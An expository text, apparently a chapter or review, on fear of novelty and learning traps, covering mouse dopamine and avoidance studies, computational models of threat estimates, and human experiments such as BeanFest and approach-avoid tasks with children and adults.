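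## Fear of novelty as a high initial estimate of threat

Unlike the new pictures that people chose between, an unfamiliar object may hurt an animal that approaches it. One possible explanation for neophobia is that an animal estimates future harm as well as future reward, and its estimate of harm starts high for things it has never tried. This would act much like a low initial value. The most direct evidence comes from mice and concerns a small region at the back of the striatum.

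### A signal that starts high and falls

In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) recorded dopamine cell activity in mice through thin optical fibers. They compared two places where these cells release dopamine, the ventral striatum and the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail. A mouse smelled an odor for one second and, a second later, received either a drop of water or nothing.

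In the 12 mice with a fiber in the tail of the striatum, a new odor produced a strong dopamine response the first time they smelled it. When nothing followed the odor, the response was significantly smaller after five presentations. In the 13 mice with a fiber in the ventral striatum, new odors produced no response, even on the first presentation. Dopamine there responded to the water, and began responding to the odor that predicted it only after two weeks of training.

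Mice that had practiced with a new odor every day for a week went through the same changes within one session. In these mice, the response in the tail fell much more slowly when an unpleasant puff of air followed the odor than when nothing did. The signal thus resembles an initial value that experience corrects, because it starts high whatever the odor predicts and then changes as the mouse learns what follows.

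However, a high initial signal is not necessarily an estimate of threat, since dopamine in the tail also responded to water and to a tone about as loud as the room's background noise. Menegas and colleagues think the signal reflects salience, or how much a stimulus stands out, and suggest that it directs attention. They also argue that the ventral striatum's lack of response is evidence against Kakade and Dayan's idea of a novelty bonus within the brain's system for predicting reward. But they note that other researchers found increased dopamine in the ventral striatum when animals entered new surroundings, so the result may not apply to every kind of novelty.

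In a further study, Menegas and colleagues (2018) found a connection with avoidance by destroying the dopamine cells that supply the tail of the striatum. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* that mice without these cells avoided unpleasant stimuli less but still chose normally between rewards. The mice also spent more time near a new object, a result that Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*.

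### What mice do with a new object

Akiti and colleagues gave each mouse two days to get used to an empty arena 60 cm square. They then fixed an object, usually a toy made of plastic building blocks, near one corner and filmed the mouse for 25 minutes a day over at least four days. Software tracked the positions of the mouse's nose, ears and tail.

In the first ten minutes with the object, all 26 mice approached it nose first, with their tails pointing away from it, which the researchers call risk assessment. After that, only some began to let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which the researchers call engagement. Some mice spent more time in the object's corner than when it was empty, and others spent less.

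These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent within 7 cm of the object on the first day correlated with the time it spent there on the second day (r = 0.87) and the fourth (r = 0.66). It did not correlate significantly with the time the mouse had spent in the same corner before the object was placed there. So a mouse that avoided the object on the first day usually kept avoiding it, although the object never harmed it.

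Akiti and colleagues also tested nine mice that had already explored the object in their home cages for half an hour a day. When these mice found it in the arena, they too began with their tails behind them, but they soon switched to engagement and spent more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it. So finding a familiar object in an unexpected place is enough to cause cautious inspection, while the newness of an object delays or prevents engagement.

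To test dopamine's role, the researchers used a toxin to destroy the dopamine cells supplying the tail of the striatum in 17 mice and gave 17 others a harmless injection. All 34 inspected the object cautiously at first. Afterward, the mice without these cells engaged with it more often and spent more time near it. The dopamine cells therefore hold back later engagement but are not necessary for the initial caution.

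In another 15 mice, the researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum. It rose when a mouse reached its closest point to the object and began to retreat. Mice with larger average responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails to it, and three never did. For a given mouse, the size of the response also predicted how it would approach the next time, but it did not predict the type of approach the mouse was currently making once the researchers had controlled for the number of earlier approaches. We would expect this if the signal changes an estimate that guides later behavior instead of directly triggering a retreat.

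### How a harmless object comes to look dangerous

Akiti and colleagues explain these results with a model that uses bootstrapped updates to estimate threat instead of reward. In their first version, the object delivers a fixed amount of threat every time the mouse reaches it. The mouse's estimate of threat on the way to the object rises until it levels off, so the mouse becomes more wary and stays that way. This version can't explain why many mice eventually engaged with the object.

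In their second version, the object does no harm. The estimate at the object starts above zero, as a tentative guess based on how the object looks, smells and feels, while the estimates for points on the way there start at zero. A simplified version needs only two estimates, U for the threat at the object and W for the threat at a point nearby. Each time the mouse walks past the nearby point to the object and nothing bad happens, it makes two updates:

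W ← W + α(U − W)

U ← U + α(0 − U)

The first update raises W, because the mouse has moved from a place that seemed safe to one that seems dangerous. The second lowers U, because no harm followed. Suppose α is 0.1 and the mouse stops approaching once W exceeds 0.5. The table compares a mouse whose U starts at 1 with one whose U starts at 2. The numbers in parentheses are the estimates the second mouse would have if it kept visiting.

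| Visits so far | U, starting at 1 | W | U, starting at 2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 | (0.70) | (0.77) |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.24 | (0.20) | (0.48) |

For the first mouse, W peaks at 0.39 and then falls toward 0. The mouse never stops visiting, so it learns that the object is harmless. For the second mouse, W passes 0.5 on the fourth visit. The mouse then stays away, although it has had no bad experience, and both of its estimates stop changing. Another 18 harmless visits would have brought W back below 0.5, but the mouse is caught in an avoidance trap and never makes them.

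After n visits, W equals nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ times the initial value of U. The initial threat therefore determines how high W rises but not when it peaks. With these numbers, a mouse that starts with U at 1.28 ends up engaging with the object, while one that starts at 1.30 ends up avoiding it. Small initial differences between animals can lead to large and lasting differences in behavior.

The full model has many points along the path, a smaller step size and a measure of uncertainty. The variance of the threat estimate is 1/n before the nth visit, so the range of plausible values narrows with experience. The mouse engages with the object if the whole range near it is below the avoidance threshold, avoids the object if the whole range is above the threshold, and inspects it cautiously if the range spans the threshold. Requiring the upper end of the range to be below the threshold before the mouse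 engages has the same effect as the penalty that an offline learner subtracts from its value estimates.

Uncertainty explains why mice are cautious at first even with a familiar object. They unlearned its initial threat in their home cages, but they are briefly unsure about it in the arena. The model also fits the effect of destroying the dopamine cells. If dopamine carries the errors that raise W, destroying these cells stops the threat near the object from building up but leaves the caution that comes from uncertainty.

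A later experiment gives some support to the idea that threat spreads backward along the path. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water from an arena with an object the researchers called a monster at the far end. Whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth and made a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter. It never hurt the mouse. All 24 mice crossed the line the first time. Over the first day, they increasingly turned back before reaching it, and they did so closer and closer to the shelter. But the noise and movement may themselves have been unpleasant, so the experiment doesn't show that an initial guess about a silent, motionless object would spread the same way.

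Another reason for caution about the model is that Akiti and colleagues chose one set of learning parameters and did not fit the model to individual mice. They also built an alternative in which the tail of the striatum predicts how much there is to learn about the object. In this version, a mouse inspects the object if the prediction is moderate and avoids it if the prediction is very high. The alternative produced the same variety of behavior, so the success of their main model is only weak evidence that the tail estimates threat.

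The model also requires negative errors when no harm comes, because otherwise the estimate at the object could not fall. Menegas and colleagues saw no clear dip in dopamine in the tail of the striatum when an expected puff of air did not arrive. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the initial threat persists after the mouse reaches the object, which might spread the negative errors over time and make them hard to detect. Alternatively, some other signal may lower the estimate.

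### The same mice, with prior beliefs and an attitude to risk

In Akiti and colleagues' model, a mouse that avoids the object stops learning about it, but the actual mice did not stay away completely. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, reanalyzed the same 26 animals and classified nine as timid, twelve as brave, and five as intermediate. The timid mice never exposed their tails to the object, but they kept making cautious visits. The brave mice engaged with it a great deal and then lost some interest, while the intermediate mice's engagement did not decline.

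Shen and Dayan's model mouse plans ahead, weighing what it might gain from exploring the object against the risk that a predator will catch it there. The arena has no predator, but the mouse doesn't know that. A confident visit satisfies its curiosity faster than a cautious one, but makes escape less likely if a predator appears.

A visit lasts two, three or four steps. The mouse believes that the probability of a predator detecting it by step τ is

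h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θτ)

where each θ is the probability of detection at that step if the mouse has escaped notice until then. If θ₂ and θ₃ are both 0.2, a visit of two steps carries a risk of 20% and one of three steps carries a risk of 36%.

The mouse is unsure of each θ and lowers its estimate after every uneventful visit. The more firmly it holds its initial belief, the more slowly its estimate falls and the longer it takes to lose its fear. Suppose two mice both start with an estimate of 25% for θ₂. The first holds this belief as if it rested on four earlier visits with one detection, and the second as if it rested on 100 visits with 25 detections. After ten uneventful visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/14, or about 7%, while the second's is 25/110, or about 23%.

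In the fits to the real mice, the average initial estimate of θ₂ was not much higher for timid mice (0.28) than for brave ones (0.22). The larger differences were that timid mice expected the danger to rise more steeply with longer visits and held their beliefs more firmly. A lasting fear of novelty may therefore depend less on a high initial estimate than on how slowly experience changes it.

Shen and Dayan represent curiosity as a limited supply that runs down during visits to the object and slowly refills while the mouse is away. A timid mouse uses up much of its curiosity on short, cautious visits before its fear has weakened enough for it to engage. It then visits only occasionally, when its curiosity has recovered. In Akiti and colleagues' model, by contrast, a mouse comes to avoid the object because its estimate of the threat there has risen.

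In Shen and Dayan's model, every visit is further evidence of safety, so even the most timid mouse should eventually engage, though this could take a very long time. By contrast, Akiti and colleagues' model predicts that some mice will avoid the object permanently. The experiment was too short to tell which is right. If timid mice started to engage after several more weeks, that would be evidence against permanent avoidance, but if they didn't, they might still do so later.

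The model mice can also differ in their attitude to risk, which the model sets with a number between 0 and 1, again called α. A mouse judges a choice by the average of the worst fraction α of its outcomes, so a mouse with α = 1 averages all of them. Suppose a visit is worth +1 with a probability of 90% and −5 with a probability of 10%. The average is 0.4, so a mouse with α = 1 goes. For a mouse with α = 0.2, the worst 20% of outcomes are half −5 and half +1, which average −2, so it stays away even though it has the same beliefs.

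Shen and Dayan could not separate this attitude from pessimistic beliefs. A mouse with a low α and moderate beliefs about danger behaves much like one with a higher α and more pessimistic beliefs. Differences in beliefs alone fitted the full range of behavior equally well, but differences in α alone did not. The data therefore support differences in belief more strongly, though the mice may also differ in attitude.

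Eight of the nine mice that already knew the object were brave. The model fitted them with lower estimates of danger and less curiosity than the brave mice for which the object was new, which makes sense after several days with the object. But it also gave them a higher α, which means more tolerance of risk in general. If α is a stable trait, those days are unlikely to have raised it, and the fitted value probably reflects some of the change in the mice's beliefs.

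Shen and Dayan's model describes the visits in more detail than Akiti and colleagues' does, and it explains why timid mice keep coming back. But in their model, visits can only get longer over time, while a few real mice made shorter ones later on. Shen and Dayan also fitted only the behavior, so their results don't show what the dopamine signal contributes.

### What sets the initial estimate of threat

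Akiti and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the physical intensity of a stimulus as its first estimate of danger. Intensity can be assessed quickly for almost any stimulus, and an animal that became careful only after an injury might not survive that injury. In their view, a very neophobic animal may be unusually sensitive to strong stimuli in general and not especially sensitive to novelty.

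Other evidence supports this. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose with the loudness of a tone, from 50 to 100 decibels. In the monster experiment, a big monster produced a stronger dopamine response than a small one, and mice avoided it more. The size comparisons used only three mice per group for dopamine and six for avoidance.

Dorfman and colleagues emphasize resemblance to past experience instead. In their neuro-behavioral model, based mainly on research in mammals, the hippocampus stores a kind of map on which similar experiences lie close together, and the amygdala attaches fear to some of them. An animal that was poisoned by a food may then avoid similar foods, which is called fear generalization. Innate fears, such as those of heights and looming shadows, add to the reaction without any learning.

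On this account, two animals can have very different initial estimates for the same object because their experiences differ. The two explanations are compatible, since intensity could raise the estimate for an object whatever else it resembles. Dorfman and colleagues base their model on existing research and do not test it in a new experiment. They also point out that a slow approach can reflect fear or a weak urge to explore. In Shen and Dayan's model, too, a mouse may stay away because it is afraid or because its curiosity has run out.

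Evolution also affects how cautious an animal should be. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, give the usual argument that failing to avoid a real danger can mean injury or death, while avoiding something harmless costs only a missed opportunity. Suppose that a new object is harmful with probability p and then costs the animal D, and that otherwise it brings a benefit of G. Approaching it is worthwhile on average only if

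p < G / (G + D)

If the harm from something new would be 99 times as large as the benefit, an animal should stay away whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. Such an animal can avoid nearly everything new without overestimating the danger. We therefore can't tell from its behavior alone whether it overestimates the danger or estimates it accurately but has much to lose.

The best level of caution also depends on the animal's environment, so a single optimistic or pessimistic default would suit few species. If the object is a new food that the animal can return to many times, the benefit may be ten times larger, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A place with many predators raises p instead. Szabo and Ringler cite evidence that animals are more neophobic where the background risk is higher, and they argue that neophobia should be fairly flexible for this reason.

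Tokay geckos show how hard it can be to predict a species' level of caution from its way of life. The geckos are prey for other animals, which suggests that they should be wary of new things. But they also invade new regions and thrive in cities, traits that researchers have linked to low neophobia. In the study, captive geckos hesitated to attack unfamiliar prey, to feed near objects and to enter an unfamiliar space.

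### Where the comparison with a low initial value breaks down

A high initial estimate of threat is most like a low initial value in its persistence, since both can lead to an avoidance trap. The initial threat varies between stimuli, but potential-based shaping also varies the starting point between states, so this does not seriously weaken the comparison. Akiti and colleagues call their initial threat a shaping bonus.

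The order of events fits less well, because a greedy learner trapped by a low initial value avoids the state from the start, whereas all 26 mice inspected the object before any settled into avoidance. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the path to the object seems safe at first, and only the object itself has a high initial threat. The combination lock is a closer parallel, except that here an untested threat spreads back from the far end and repels the mouse.

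Another difference is that a Q-learner combines everything good and bad about an action into one number, while mice seem to keep the two apart. If an action brings a reward of 3 and a harm of 3, the Q-learner gives it a value of 0, the same as an action that brings neither. In the monster experiment, dopamine in the tail of the mice's striatum responded to the monster but not to water, while dopamine in the neighboring dorsolateral striatum responded to water.

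The behavior of the mice suggests the same thing. Over several sessions they collected the water more and more often, but after crossing the line they still returned to the shelter faster than when there was no monster. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the mice had learned to overcome the threat while still expecting it. They also found that one type of neuron in the tail promotes avoidance and another helps the mouse overcome it. Dorfman and colleagues describe something similar in fear extinction, where an animal learns that something is safe but keeps the old fear memory, so the fear can return. By contrast, an ordinary value update leaves no separate record of the old estimate.

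Separate estimates also let an animal stop avoiding something before it becomes less afraid. A mouse that gets thirsty enough may go for the water even though its estimate of threat hasn't changed, and then discover that nothing bad happens. A greedy learner with a fixed reward scale has no changing needs that could lead it to try an action it has rejected.

Unlike a Q-learner, a mouse can look at and smell an object from a distance, ready to run, much as SafeMDP takes its measurements from safe places. But cautious inspection may not provide the evidence it needs. In Shen and Dayan's model, a two-step visit lowers the mouse's estimate of θ₂ but doesn't change its estimate of θ₃. If the estimate of θ₃ starts at 0.5, a mouse that makes only two-step visits will still expect at least a 50% chance of detection on a three-step visit, however many short visits it has survived.

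## Caution in people that is never put to the test

People often have to decide whether to try something, such as an unfamiliar food. Psychologists study such decisions with approach-or-avoid tasks, in which the participant sees an object on each trial and either approaches or avoids it. Approaching brings a gain or a loss that shows what kind of object it is, while avoiding brings no outcome and no information. In bandit terms, the participant chooses between an uncertain lever and one that always gives a reward of 0.

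The objects in these tasks share features such as shape and color, so participants can guess the value of an untried object from their experience with similar ones. The object's initial value then depends on what it resembles, as Dorfman and colleagues argue it does for animals.

### Good beans that players refuse

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had students play a computer game called BeanFest, in which the player has to survive in a world that contains only beans. The beans range from round to oblong and have few or many speckles. The player starts with 100 units of energy and loses one on every trial. Eating a good bean adds 10 units, and eating a bad one takes away 10. No simple rule separates the two kinds, so players have to learn which combinations of shape and speckles are good. The students saw 36 beans three times each, then classified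 beans as good or bad without feedback.

In the first experiment, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. They ate over 60% of the beans in the first round, so they had not started out cautious. In later rounds they ate fewer of the bad beans but no more of the good ones.

Fazio and colleagues' explanation is that players find out when they wrongly eat a bean but not when they wrongly refuse one. Denrell explains underestimation in general the same way. Fazio and colleagues tested their explanation with 208 students in a version of the game that used points instead of energy. Players who also saw what each refused bean would have done classified good and bad beans equally well, while those who saw outcomes only for the beans they accepted still classified bad beans better than good ones.

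Seeing every outcome changed which mistakes players made, but overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. The first experiment suggests how this is possible, since its scores are what we would expect from players who knew 38% of each kind of bean and guessed the rest, calling 63% of those bad. If these players had guessed good and bad equally often, they would have been right about 69% of each kind, which is the same average accuracy. Players may therefore have known no more about bad beans than about good ones, and leaned toward "bad" when unsure.

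Players also tended to call new beans bad. In the first experiment, they did so 61% of the time for beans that were equally similar to the nearest good bean and the nearest bad one. This tendency remained in the second experiment even when players saw every outcome, so a lack of feedback cannot be the whole cause. Fazio and colleagues conclude that resemblance to something bad affects judgments more than resemblance to something good. New beans then start with lower estimates than the evidence justifies, which makes avoidance traps more likely.

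Making players bolder reduced the gap in their accuracy between good and bad beans. In an experiment with 137 students, good beans were worth +10 and bad ones −2 for one group, and +2 and −10 for the other. By the same reasoning as for a wary animal, the first group should accept any bean that is less than 83% likely to be bad, and the second only those less than 17% likely to be bad. In practice the groups differed much less, with the first accepting 73% of beans and the second 63%. But the first group still had a smaller accuracy gap, and in both groups players who accepted more beans tended to have smaller gaps.

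### When one feature seems to be enough

In BeanFest, players may make mistakes because similar beans are hard to tell apart. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) used objects that were easy to distinguish. Its 101 online participants played beekeepers who visited hives with 16 varieties of cartoon bee. The bees had two or six legs, striped or spotted bodies, single or double wings, and antennae or none. Varieties with a certain combination of two features, such as two legs and a striped body, were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and from a dangerous one cost 10 cents.

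Suppose a striped bee with two legs stings a participant, who concludes that all two-legged bees sting. The participant then avoids every two-legged bee, including the friendly spotted ones. All the six-legged bees give honey, so nothing the participant sees afterward contradicts the false rule. Unlike the hot stove effect, which requires bad luck with a varying payout, this error can arise even though each variety of bee always gives the same result.

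The false rule, which is to avoid all two-legged bees, also works fairly well, so a participant has little reason to doubt it. It gives the right choice for 12 of the 16 varieties. Over one visit to each variety, it earns 16 cents, compared with 24 cents for the correct rule and a loss of 16 cents for harvesting from every hive.

In a final test without feedback, participants who had seen outcomes only for the hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who had also seen what the avoided hives would have given. The first group's choices fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so they were not just guessing more. They also tended to think that more of the hives were dangerous (36% compared with 28%; the true figure was 25%), although this difference was not quite significant. The first group did not earn significantly less than the second, partly because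 a few people in the second group harvested from nearly every hive.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated a learner that judges each object by its resemblance to remembered ones and learns which features to attend to. It fell into the trap when it saw outcomes only for the objects it approached. It avoided the trap when it saw just as many outcomes for objects picked at random, so the problem was the selection of outcomes rather than their number. A version that attended equally to all features also avoided the trap, but it learned more slowly, and it did worse than the version with selective attention when every outcome was shown.

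In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) report further experiments in which they gave the objects more distinctive appearances, hid some of the features or made the outcomes vary, expecting these changes to help people avoid this trap. None of the changes made the trap less common, and some made learning worse in general. When participants saw outcomes only after approaching, fewer than a quarter learned the two-feature rule, but most learned it when they saw every outcome. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two eye-tracking experiments, with 324 people in total, in which many people also relied on one feature and missed rewards.

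The one remedy that clearly worked is often unavailable outside the laboratory. Rich and Gureckis give the example of a firm that sees how well the people it hires perform, but rarely learns how the applicants it rejects would have done.

### Children who pay to find out

People can also escape the trap by trying things they expect to be bad. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) found that young children often do this. The task used 16 wooden blocks with black or white spots or stripes. Blocks with one combination, such as white stripes, made a machine show a sad face and lost the player two stickers, while all other blocks earned one. Adults played for stars worth 2 cents each. In a first test with 42 adults, 10% learned the correct rule and 69% settled on a rule based on only one feature.

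Liquin and Gopnik then compared 45 adults with 64 children aged 4 to 7. On each of the first four trials, participants chose whether to try the block, then predicted whether it was good or bad before seeing any outcome. The table's second column covers the whole game, and its third is an estimate from those first four trials.

| Age | Good blocks tried | Chance of trying a block expected to be bad | Stickers or stars at the end |
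|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

The age groups made similar predictions, but the children were much more willing to act against their predictions. Their odds of learning the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were also higher, about ten times the adults' odds for the younger children and over three times for the older children. Once Liquin and Gopnik took into account how many blocks each person had tried, age made no detectable difference to these odds.

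These results do not fit the idea that children simply start with higher value estimates, because the children often tried blocks that they expected would make them lose stickers. Their behavior looks more like the result of a bonus for exploring, or of random choice. However, a prediction of "good" or "bad" does not show how sure someone is, and Liquin and Gopnik point out that the children may have been less certain than adults who made the same prediction.

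To find out whether children also reason differently, the researchers tested 64 children aged 4 and 5 and 70 adults, this time deciding in advance which blocks each person would see. Half of each group saw all four combinations, as children usually had when they chose for themselves. The other half saw only three, closer to what adults had usually seen. The missing combination was a good one that shared either color or pattern with the bad one.

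| Age | Learned the correct rule after seeing all four | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 59% | 16% |
| Adults | 43% | 6% |

Most of the difference in learning thus came from the evidence people had seen. A one-feature rule is a reasonable conclusion for someone who has seen three combinations, since it fits all three. The children did somewhat better than the adults with either kind of evidence, though not significantly (p = 0.08), so the study cannot rule out that children also draw slightly better conclusions. Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky (2023), in *The benefits of immature cognitive control*, propose that children escape these traps because they spread their attention more widely.

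The children paid for what they learned, and the youngest finished with significantly fewer rewards than the adults. In such a short game, avoiding a doubtful block can be the better choice. Each combination comes up four times. Trying a doubtful one at the first opportunity costs 2 if it is bad, but if it is good the player can earn 1 on all four occasions. With a probability p that it is good, trying it pays on average only if

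4p > 2(1 − p)

so p has to be above 1/3. If each combination came up 16 times, p would only have to be above 1/9. An adult who was 80% sure that a block was bad was therefore right to leave it alone in this game, but would have been wrong to do so in the longer one.

The youngest children also kept trying blocks when they had nothing left to learn. After the experimenter explained and demonstrated which blocks were good, these children still put 57% of the bad ones on the machine, while adults put on 7%. Liquin and Gopnik suggest that children may enjoy making the machine react. They also found no clear age difference when participants had to apply what they had learned to blocks of a new color, so the children's advantage may be limited to the objects they had tried.

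### Avoiding uncertainty without learning less

In the tasks above, avoiding something uncertain also protects people from a loss. Abir and colleagues removed this motive in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Their 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colors, to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given color. On every trial, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. The cards paid nothing, and participants earned money only for correct answers in a later test.

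People usually chose the table they knew less about, which is the sensible way to learn. But when they were very uncertain about both tables, which happened on about a fifth of trials, they preferred the one they knew better. This gave them less information per card, yet they decided faster and did not learn less overall. Abir and colleagues suggest that this preference saves mental effort.

This kind of avoidance probably does little harm because it tends to end by itself. As people learn more about the better-known table, their total uncertainty falls, and they start to prefer the less familiar one. Someone who refuses a bean, however, gets no information that could lead to a different choice next time.

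### Fear, avoidance and exposure

A false belief about a cartoon bee costs a few cents, but the same process may help real fears persist. Someone who stops flying after one frightening flight never has the uneventful flights that would weaken the fear.

*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes how researchers model such learning with the same update rule they use for rewards. In a typical experiment, a picture comes before an electric shock, which counts as −1. If the person's estimate for the picture has reached −1 and the step size is 0.3, showing the picture five times without a shock raises the estimate to −0.17. If the person avoids the picture instead, the estimate isn't updated and stays at −1.

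Exposure therapy uses these updates. The patient repeatedly encounters the feared thing without the expected harm, and the fear usually decreases. The therapist arranges encounters that the patient would otherwise avoid, much as Liquin and Gopnik showed adults the blocks they would have left alone.

However, the fear sometimes returns. The usual explanation, which Dorfman and colleagues give for animals, is that a new association with safety leaves the old fear in place. In one study that Yamamori and Robinson review, fear was more likely to return in people who tended to form a new association than in those who changed the old one. In rodents, fear returned less when the number of shocks fell gradually than when the shocks stopped suddenly. But among people with post-traumatic stress disorder, those who relived the trauma more were less inclined to form new safety associations, the opposite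 of what the first study would suggest.

### A warning in place of a bad experience

Most of the learning traps in these experiments begin when people generalize too widely from a bad experience, rather than with an inherited default. *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"* (Bordalo, 2025) likewise traces learning traps to poor generalization from early experiences. A greedy learner with a low enough initial value never tries the object. In contrast, BeanFest players ate most of the beans at first, and 93% of the adults in Liquin and Gopnik's study tried the first block.

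People can also become cautious without a bad experience. The first block in that comparison was always good, and the second differed from it in both color and pattern. Only 29% of the adults tried the second block, even though they had not yet lost anything. They seem to have assumed that a block unlike the good one would be bad. This is not evidence of an inherited default either, because they knew from the instructions that some blocks would take away two stars.

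Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, found a more general kind of caution in 62 people who played a bandit game with six levers. Each pull could win or lose up to 2 Swiss francs, and levers sometimes switched from mostly winning to mostly losing or back. The model that fitted best subtracted a penalty from levers that players knew little about and added a bonus for levers that might have changed. The penalty resembles the one that offline learners subtract, and it applies even if the lever has never paid badly. It also increased earnings in simulations of the game. The model does not show whether the players were already cautious before the game or became so in response to the possible losses.

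The closest thing to a test of caution that is present from the start is another BeanFest experiment, in which 75 students read a note supposedly from an earlier player, with a comment from a second player who had found it helpful. The note said either that round beans with few speckles were good or that they were bad, and for some players this was false. Players told that bad beans were good soon found out, and by the fourth such bean they avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Most of those told that good beans were bad kept refusing them throughout the game and still called many of them bad at the end.

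The false warning acts like a pessimistic initial value and the false recommendation like an optimistic one, but only if players believe the note. In an earlier version with milder wording and no second player, only about half of the players acted on the note at first, and only those players showed the same pattern.

A player who reads a warning has still learned caution from someone else. To demonstrate an inherited default, researchers would have to find caution at a first encounter that the individual's own history cannot explain. With animals, they could swap some newborns between a population with many predators and one with few, then give each animal an object unlike anything it has met. The difference in caution would probably be inherited if the swapped animals behaved like their biological parents, and probably learned if they behaved like their foster parents. With people, researchers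 could test whether identical twins behave more alike toward invented objects than fraternal twins do, although identical twins may also have had more similar experiences.

Such a study would also have to show that the caution comes from a low estimate. As in BeanFest, half of the participants could see the outcomes of whatever they avoid. If participants avoid an object because they underestimate its value, those who see its outcomes should start to approach it, while the others should keep avoiding it. If both groups keep avoiding it, they more likely dislike risk in a way that information does not change.

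People can also inherit caution through culture, and BeanFest could test this with successive generations of real players. Each player would write a note for the next, with some chains starting from a false warning and others from a false recommendation. The recommendation should disappear quickly, because anyone who follows it learns that it is wrong. The warning would last until someone ignored it and corrected the note. If 30% of players did so, a false warning would have a 17% chance of lasting through five generations.
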